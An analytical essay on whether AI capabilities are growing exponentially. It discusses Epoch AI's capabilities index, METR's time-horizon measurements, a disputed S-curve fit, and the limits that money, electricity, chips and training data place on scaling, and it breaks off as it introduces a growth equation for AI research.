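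The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale, which has no maximum, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

One number can't describe everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images. The tests also emphasize mathematics and reasoning, so the index measures progress in those fields better than in office work or conversation.

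Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025. The 90% interval for the size of the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on artificial data and found that it showed an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. But the 2024 speed-up also appears in other measures and roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which makes a false alarm less likely.

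Epoch AI later compared how well eight kinds of curve fit four measures. Three had accelerated, and the best fit was usually one straight line for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The speed-up may also be smaller on tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

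Almost all of the eight curves could only rise steadily or accelerate, and none was an S-curve, so the comparison was poorly suited to finding a slowdown. A simple check of Epoch AI's record of leading models, with data up to 1 September 2026, partly makes up for this and shows no visible slowdown. The best score rose from 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached about 167 in September, slightly above the trend.

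Measurement error could still hide a recent slowdown. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate. As models improve, fewer questions on the existing tests can distinguish the best model from the second best.

In the latest figures, Globaia, a website that charts global trends, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI's September trend line had projected 168 for that month, with an upper limit of about 174. The two figures may not be on quite the same scale, because Epoch AI refits the index as it adds results. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, for example, while Epoch AI's September table gives it 126.

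Globaia also reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, did an analysis using Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. Adding other companies' models reduces the speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4 times, so part of the speed-up may be Anthropic catching up with them.

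### Why the same line can be linear or exponential

A test score that rises 15 points every year is growing linearly. Whether ability is growing exponentially depends on how much ability each additional point represents.

METR's time horizon, another open-ended scale, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 15 points a year means three doublings, or an eightfold increase, so the same models improve linearly on the index and exponentially on the time horizon.

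Ho and colleagues found a similar result for training compute. Within three families of Llama models, ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Their estimates imply that a year of progress at the frontier raises ability about as much as multiplying compute by 26 with the same training methods. This figure is very rough, and estimates for the individual families range from 16 to 98.

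Progress on even a single test can be described as either exponential growth or an S-curve. If the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 0.58 a month, as they did on average in the first nine months of the ARC-AGI-2 record, the odds multiply by about 1.8 every month. The odds then grow exponentially and the log-odds grow linearly, while the score follows an S-curve.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability* disputes that such intervals mean much. It compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, because the spacing comes from the statistical model. This seems right. The index can show that progress is faster than it used to be, but not that ability in general is growing exponentially.

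### The sceptics' case

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 blog post, criticises charts in which Wharton professor Ethan Mollick drew exponential curves through the scores on four tests. The post objects that an exponential soon passes 100%, the maximum score. Mollick's curve for GDPval, which compares models with human professionals, doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% within five or six weeks of the post. His curve for GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, already overestimated the scores of the eight newest models. The post argues that logistic curves fit better and concludes that the tests are evidence of slowing improvement.

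The criticism of the charts is correct, since nobody should fit an exponential to a percentage, but a flattening score doesn't show that ability is slowing. Under the formula at the start of this section, ability that grows at a constant rate produces a logistic score, so we should expect the score to flatten whether or not ability is slowing. To show a slowdown, a sceptic would need to find it in the log-odds of a sound test, or in harder tests where the best models aren't yet close to the maximum score.

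The post's other, stronger objection is that models may score better because companies let them run longer and spend more on each answer. On a set of logic puzzles called Pencil Puzzle Bench, the leading model cost $8.08 per attempt, while a much weaker one released a few months earlier cost $0.28. Some of the apparent progress on such tests therefore comes from higher spending. Spending cannot explain all of it, because the cost of reaching a given score has been falling quickly. But neither the percentages nor the ECI separates the effect of spending from improvement in the models. A chart of scores at a fixed cost per question would be better evidence of how fast the models are improving.

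## METR's time horizons and the dispute over a sigmoid fit

METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, is the best-known evidence that AI capabilities are growing exponentially. In early 2026 three researchers fitted an S-curve to it and concluded that the fastest growth might already be over. Their curve can now be checked against results from newer models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

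According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. Longer tasks should therefore be harder for them, and METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

METR's original study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering. They included 66 very short tasks, a mixed set in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and several research problems designed to take an expert about eight hours. Time Horizon 1.1, a new version released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. A program marks every answer.

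*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR determined how long each task takes humans. Software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a success curve to its results:

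ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · log₂(h / t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is about 70 minutes. Together these imply a β of 0.41 and the following chances of success:

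| Human time for the task | Chance that Claude Opus 4.6 completes it |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

A 12-hour horizon means that the model can do half of the tasks like METR's that take a person 12 hours. The model may work for more or less time than that, since METR ignores how long it takes. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, so the horizon doesn't show that the model can do half of all 12-hour jobs.

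### The published doubling times

METR has published several doubling times, which differ mainly because they cover different periods. The January 2026 figures come from its post "Time Horizon 1.1".

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
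| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

The last figure is second-hand, taken by Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, from a report in The Information about METR's 20 November update. The 89-day figure may be slightly too low, because METR found an error in March 2026 and lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is used. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 5.8 doublings longer. Models would reach a one-month horizon around the start of 2029 if the doubling time were seven months, or in the middle of 2027 if it were four.

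### The S-curve of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max on 19 November 2025. To these they fitted a logistic curve:

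h(d) = K · σ(r · (d − d₀))

where h is the time horizon of a model released on date d, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and d₀ is the date of the inflection point. METR had also tried a sigmoid and reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues got 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint appeared.

They then proposed a more detailed model, in which a language model's capability is the product of two parts:

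h(d) = γ₁ · base(d) · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning(d))

Base capability comes from pretraining and other training that doesn't teach the model to reason at length. Reasoning multiplies it, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When both are modeled as S-curves, the best fit puts the inflection point of base capability on 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, base capability was already flattening when reasoning models arrived, but rapid early gains from reasoning kept total capability growing without a visible slowdown.

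Ge and colleagues compared several fits by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the fitted and measured horizons. The square root of that error is roughly the size of a typical miss, and it must be in minutes because no horizon was longer than a few hours.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 |
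| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The single S-curve has a far lower error than the exponential, but Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair. They fitted the single S-curve by minimising this error, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks. The two-part exponential in the last row shows how little the ranking means. It includes METR's exponential as a special case, with γ₂ close to zero, so it could hardly have done worse than METR's curve if it had been fitted to minimise this error. Its error is more than eight times as large because it was fitted to the success rates instead.

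The date when growth in base capability supposedly began to slow is also weakly supported. Apart from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work with or without extended reasoning, the newest model on their list without reasoning training is Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. The list therefore has almost no data on base capability after that date. OpenAI's later measurements of its pretrained models, which cover only code, suggest that growth did not slow.

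Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. They also admitted that, like METR, they had tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to. But in their abstract they make a stronger claim, that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and a good fit for one alternative isn't enough to establish that.

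The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes the same claims and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. It also has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, where the preprint's title was a question about whether they were.

### Fitting minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. This choice determines which models the curve has to match closely.

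Suppose a curve is 10% too low for each of four time horizons that *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives in round numbers.

| Model | Horizon (minutes) | Miss (minutes) | Share of squared error, in minutes | Share of squared error, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Under 0.001% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.05% | 25% |
| o1 | 40 | 4 | 4.7% | 25% |
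| GPT-5 | 180 | 18 | 95.2% | 25% |

When error is measured in minutes, almost all of it comes from GPT-5. Putting GPT-3.5's horizon at two minutes, four times the correct value, would add less error than missing GPT-5's by 1%. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the few models released since late 2024, and hardly at all on the five years of growth before that. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% error counts the same for every model.

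Logarithms are better here because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, runs from about half to about twice its estimate of 4.9 hours. An error of an hour is therefore unremarkable for such a model but would be absurd for GPT-4. Somebody who cares only about the next few months could still reasonably give recent models more weight, but then the fit has very few data points. In this case they all came from a 14-month period, in which exponential growth can easily look like the middle of an S-curve.

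### What a product of S-curves does

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem to show that several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential before levelling off. They considered k components whose inflection points are spaced α apart, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, measured so that each component on its own starts by growing at a rate of 1. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for f in each period, but one can see the pattern more easily from the growth rate. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The growth rate of a logistic curve is its initial rate times the share of the ceiling that remains free, so each component contributes

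1 − σ(x − iα)

This is close to 1 well before the component's inflection point, exactly a half at that point and close to 0 well after it. The total growth rate is therefore roughly the number of components that have not yet reached their inflection points. It starts near k and falls by about one each time a component matures. With three components and inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12, the calculation gives:

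| Time | Components past their inflection point | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.1 | 5.7 |

Growth is truly exponential only before time 4. Ge and colleagues describe the middle period as "squared exponential growth", which may sound faster than exponential. In fact f is then roughly

exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

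and its growth rate falls steadily, as they point out themselves. So a fixed set of components cannot sustain a constant growth rate once the first has matured. New ones have to keep arriving to replace those that mature.

In the theorem, every component grows at full speed from the beginning, so total growth can only slow down. In the two-part model, growth can speed up because reasoning adds nothing until somebody invents it, then multiplies what is already there. The two-part model is much closer to what happened after 2024, when doubling times got shorter.

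As with the envelope curve of computing, growth continues in either version only if new breakthroughs arrive on time. Ge and colleagues seem right that we can't judge from a curve fit whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, only from knowledge of the field.

### Testing the single S-curve

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' fit is twice the horizon on the inflection date. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, reported that on METR's original tasks OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 110 minutes. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 in July. A straight line between these two points gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

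The reported mean squared error of 27.37 across fifteen models limits how wrong this estimate can be. The total squared error is about 411, so the curve can't miss any one model by more than about 20 minutes, and its ceiling must lie between 2.4 and 4.3 hours.

Anthropic had already released a model that exceeded this ceiling, Claude Opus 4.5, before the preprint came out. It appeared in November 2025, within days of the last model on Ge and colleagues' list. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview from the first days of January, gives its horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure comes from the original tasks, so it needs no adjustment, and it is at least 84 minutes above the curve. The square of that gap is about 17 times the total squared error for all 15 models, so including Claude Opus 4.5 would have changed the fit substantially.

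Claude Opus 4.5's result alone doesn't settle the matter, because the lower end of its interval on the newer tasks is only 2.7 hours. The later models are stronger evidence, but METR measured them with the newer tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and about three hours on the newer ones. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling in the same proportion gives about 4.5 hours.

| Model | Date | Horizon (hours) | Ceiling for that set of tasks (hours) | Horizon as a multiple of the ceiling |
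|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mar 2026 | At least 16 | 4.5 | At least 3.5 |

The date for Claude Mythos Preview is the date METR evaluated it. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, which is still above the adjusted ceiling. These measurements use many of the same tasks, so they are not fully independent, but only a very large error would bring all four models back under the curve.

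Absolute growth didn't peak in June 2025 either. Horizons rose by about 12 minutes a month from o3 to GPT-5, and by about 170 minutes a month from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The second figure is very uncertain, but growth on an S-curve should have slowed after the inflection point. Alexander gave the fit first place in his Astral Codex Ten list of misidentified sigmoids, which is a fair judgment of the single S-curve.

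Udny Yule's test for populations leads to the same conclusion without an estimate of the ceiling. On a logistic curve, percentage growth must fall from the start. METR's doubling time has shortened from about seven months to about four, so percentage growth has risen. The whole record since 2019 therefore cannot be a single logistic curve, but it could be a series of them, as Ge and colleagues' two-part model proposes.

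### How the other forecasts did

The two-part model is harder to test, because Ge and colleagues expected it to stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and level off only afterwards. Reasoning reaches half its maximum at its inflection point in June 2026, so it can at most double the horizon after that. Base capability passed half its maximum in 2024, so it can also at most double the horizon. If the horizon doubled every seven months from GPT-5's three hours, it would be about eight hours in June 2026, and the model's ceiling would be, roughly estimated, at most 32 hours.

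According to Faisal, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours, a working week. That would be above even this generous limit, but the figure is second-hand and comes from another set of tasks, so it is evidence against the two-part model but doesn't refute it.

METR's long-run exponential was also much too low, though it came closer than the single S-curve. The trend since 2019, a doubling every seven months, would have raised GPT-5's three-hour time horizon to six hours by March 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16.

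Cotra (2026), a forecaster who works at METR, describes how this happened to her in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for a possible speed-up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

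The failure of the single S-curve doesn't show that any particular exponential is right, because an S-curve with a much higher ceiling is also compatible with all of METR's measurements. Ge and colleagues were right that forecasts based on this chart are fragile, though the error was in the opposite direction from the one they emphasised. A better way to choose between curves is to fit them to the earlier models and see how well they predict the later ones, as Epoch AI did in its comparison of trends. Even then, with so few frontier models, it is hard to distinguish an exponential from an S-curve whose ceiling is still far away.

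### Running out of long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks that are too hard for it. The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people about 30 hours, and there are few of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which is why its interval extends from 5.3 hours to about 60, twice the length of the longest task. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. According to Lee, METR's David Rein also stressed how noisy these results are.

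The problem is worse because Claude Opus 4.6's chance of success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that a small change in its results moves its 50% horizon a long way. If it completed 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the same slope, that horizon would be nearly 17 hours instead of 12. The 80% horizon depends less on the longest tasks. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, it rose only 1.4-fold, from about 49 to 70 minutes, while the 50% horizon rose 2.4-fold.

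METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so its figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower limit. In June 2026, METR published three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said the results were not robust. By then, the chart could no longer show whether growth was speeding up, holding steady or beginning to slow.

### Equal factors, unequal gains

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of the time horizon on METR's chart represents the same gain in ability. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks, using a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need for a task, whereas they let the data determine the shape of that relationship.

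They found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For AI models, a 25-minute task is typically not much harder than a 3-minute one. A slightly better model can therefore start solving most of the tasks in that range at about the same time, and its horizon jumps from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase but takes a much larger improvement.

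On all 12 measures they used, their curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight-line version did. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For an individual model, the improvement was usually too small to distinguish from chance.

This weakens METR's overall trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's straight line runs through the flat stretch and uses results from all the tasks, so its horizons seem to track general ability on those tasks quite well, even where they are wrong about task length. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth in the chart.

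The result is more worrying for the future, because nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond a day of human work. If difficulty has another flat stretch, a modest improvement in the models could raise horizons sharply. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons could level off while the models keep improving at the same pace. Somebody looking only at the chart would probably mistake that levelling off for an S-curve in AI capability.

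### The November update and real work

METR has now added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

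METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment. Its staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on coding, where a computer can check the answers, may not carry over to this kind of work. However, the results come from a single date, so they don't show whether the gap between the two kinds of task is growing.

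Witkin had made a related complaint about the original chart in *Against the METR graph*. He objects that its tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other people or agents, seldom require using limited resources economically, and rarely penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. If these people were all twice as fast as typical programmers, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. A bias that grew with task length would be more serious because it would change the trend.

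Data from AI companies allow a rough comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are less than a tenth of those METR measured on its own tasks, but they imply a doubling time of about five months, not much longer than METR's. The estimate is crude because it uses two success rates for each month, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed the kinds of tasks they give agents.

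In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data, arguing that the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening. Both readings could be correct. A model can get much better at tasks it used to fail without becoming reliable at them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on METR's own tasks, and a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs reliability.

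## What could slow AI progress and what could speed it up

Measurements of AI progress so far fit both an exponential and an S-curve with a distant ceiling, so it is more useful to ask what has produced the growth and whether that can continue. Companies improve their models by using more compute and finding training methods that get more out of the same compute. More compute takes money, chips and electricity, and pretraining also takes text. None of these can keep growing at its present rate for long. Better methods come from research, and AI systems now do some of that research, so progress might also speed up.

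Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fourfold a year. That is faster than mobile phone adoption and genome sequencing at their peaks, when they grew twofold and 3.3-fold a year. The study considers four possible constraints: electricity, chip production, data, and delays during training when some calculations have to wait for others.

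*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that companies could probably carry out training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about ten thousand times the compute of GPT-4. Electricity would run short first, then chips. If compute grows fourfold a year, training runs would reach that size just under seven years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. By this estimate, the trend could last until about 2030, but going further would take many new power plants and chip factories.

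### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. The table shows their investment if it kept growing at that rate, with world output assumed to be $120 trillion in 2026 and to grow by 5% a year in current dollars.

| Year | Investment by the four firms (trillions of dollars) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.7 | 0.6% |
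| 2028 | 2.3 | 1.7% |
| 2030 | 7.1 | 4.9% |
| 2032 | 22 | 14% |
| 2034 | 70 | 39% |
| 2036 | 219 | 112% |

If the four companies kept increasing their investment by 77% a year, in 2036 they would be investing more than the whole world produces. The world invests only about a quarter of its output, in things like houses, roads and factories, so by 2032 the four companies would already account for more than half of all investment. That growth can therefore hardly last beyond the early 2030s, and shareholders may end it well before then.

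So far, revenue has grown quickly too. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. But the companies spend about as fast as they earn. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is more than its annualised revenue in August. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

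Investors therefore have to believe that the next, more expensive model will also pay for itself. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that, on current trends, a frontier model in 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars. According to a longer report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, investment, data, hardware and energy can probably all keep growing until then, but a change in investors' mood is among the most credible reasons they might not. Aircraft speed stalled partly because buyers lost interest, and AI could stall for the same reason while it still had plenty of room to improve.

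### Electricity, chips and building time

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would mean 2.5-fold growth a year, a little slower than the threefold growth of 2023 to 2025. If OpenAI kept growing 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2030, it would need about 190 gigawatts, while the whole United States now uses about 500 gigawatts on average.

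The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That is an average of 108 gigawatts for all data centres combined. The agency underestimated solar power for years and may be underestimating data centres. Even at twice the projected figure, OpenAI would leave little for anyone else if it stayed on its trend. Compute can grow faster than electricity use because each generation of chips does more work per watt, so Epoch AI still expected the leading companies' compute to grow roughly fourfold for another year.

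Very large sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* compares two data centres that need more than a gigawatt. Crusoe, a data-centre company, aimed to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts within about two years of starting construction, while Meta's Hyperion will take four or five. Significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. A company that needs two years for each tenfold increase in size can grow 3.2-fold a year, but one that needs four or five can grow only 1.6- to 1.8-fold, unless it starts the next site before finishing the last. Starting early means committing the money before knowing whether the previous increase was worthwhile.

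Growth in computing power for AI has come more from adding chips than from making each chip faster. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the roughly 24,000 chips that OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 planned for Abilene in 2026. Raw compute rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The number of chips accounts for a factor of about 19 and the speed of each chip for about 8. If companies could afford only the same number of chips each year, and chips kept improving at that rate, compute in the largest systems would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

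A temporary shortage can look like a permanent limit. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It then expects a return to the trend within months, as larger sites open. A chart made in mid-2027 of the largest data centre over time would show a plateau, but construction schedules would already show that it was about to end.

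### Training data

The best amount of text for pretraining a model grows roughly with the square root of the compute used. If compute grows fourfold every year, the amount of text therefore needs to double every year. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that year that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people. If text use doubled every year from Llama 3's level, it would reach that total in a little over four years, around 2028. Epoch AI itself estimated that models would use up the supply between 2026 and 2032.

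These dates are less firm than the ones for money and electricity, because developers have several ways around a shortage of text. They can train on the same text more than once, or have models write new text. They can also rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers rather than more text. Such problems are harder to write for abilities that a computer can't grade, so a shortage of text might slow progress in those abilities but have little effect on the subjects that most benchmarks cover.

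### Ord's forecast of a slowdown from 2027

Ord took the poor returns to reinforcement learning as a reason to expect advanced AI later than many people do. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben West asked him where AI was on its current S-curve. West also asked whether straight-line progress until the end of the year would be evidence of a new S-curve on top of the old one.

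Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026, and said his predictions were "more about appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought companies could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and another tenfold after that, and that a lot of new compute was about to arrive. METR's time horizons might also keep rising because companies were spending more on each answer, which the chart leaves out. He expected scaling to continue but to contribute less to progress, "maybe half as big a deal". In the same thread he predicted that companies would go back to getting what they could from pretraining, which OpenAI has since done.

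People who disagreed with Ord mostly pointed to sources of progress other than spending. Epoch AI argued that high costs don't last. If the first AI that can do some complex job costs $50,000 to run, and prices fall tenfold a year, the job costs $500 two years later. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, made a similar argument about training. Better algorithms make the same compute about three times as effective each year, and better hardware adds a further factor of 1.4. Together they have the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy.

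Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, also considered a slowdown likely but was less sure than Ord. It estimated that AI companies had packed about two years of ordinary progress into the jump of 2024 and 2025 without raising compute costs any faster than before. Its best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, though progress might speed up instead.

The capability measures showed no slowdown up to the autumn of 2026. This counts somewhat against the LessWrong guess but not against Ord's forecast, since he expected growth to continue that year. His forecast will be easier to judge by the end of 2027, although strong progress then could mean that he was wrong about scaling or that somebody had found a new way to use compute, which he allowed for.

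### Slower growth without a ceiling

If investment can't keep growing at its present rate, AI progress may slow down, but it need not level off. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much it might slow. In their model, time horizons grow at the rate

g_Y = s · (g_C + g_A)

Here g_C is the growth rate of training compute, g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and s is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% increase in training compute or algorithmic efficiency. They assume that researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, which also need compute. After an adjustment period, g_A is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth halves, the growth rate of time horizons also halves.

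Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose almost linearly with training compute, and one slope fitted both families quite well. The line flattened a little for the largest models, which seems to be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text. They do not consider the evidence decisive.

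OpenAI's spending forecasts showed growth slowing from about 2028. In a projection based on those forecasts, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the straight-line trend. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than on the trend. Horizons keep doubling in both cases, but more slowly, and neither projection has a maximum.

If growth in compute slows, the effect on AI progress depends heavily on whether better algorithms need more compute. Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and that compute growth then drops to the 1.4-fold that better hardware provides. If algorithms keep improving as before, a seven-month doubling time for the time horizon lengthens to about 12 months. If they slow in proportion to compute, it lengthens to about 29. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month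 takes 3.4 doublings, or a little over three years in the first case and eight in the second.

The recent record suggests that the second case is too pessimistic. Horizons have been doubling about every four months even though compute growth has not sped up to match, probably largely because of reinforcement learning. But an invention that large may not happen again, so it is risky to project a growth rate that includes its effect.

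### A growth equation for AI research

Economists usually describe research with an equation from the work of Charles Jones in the 1990s. For AI it reads

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

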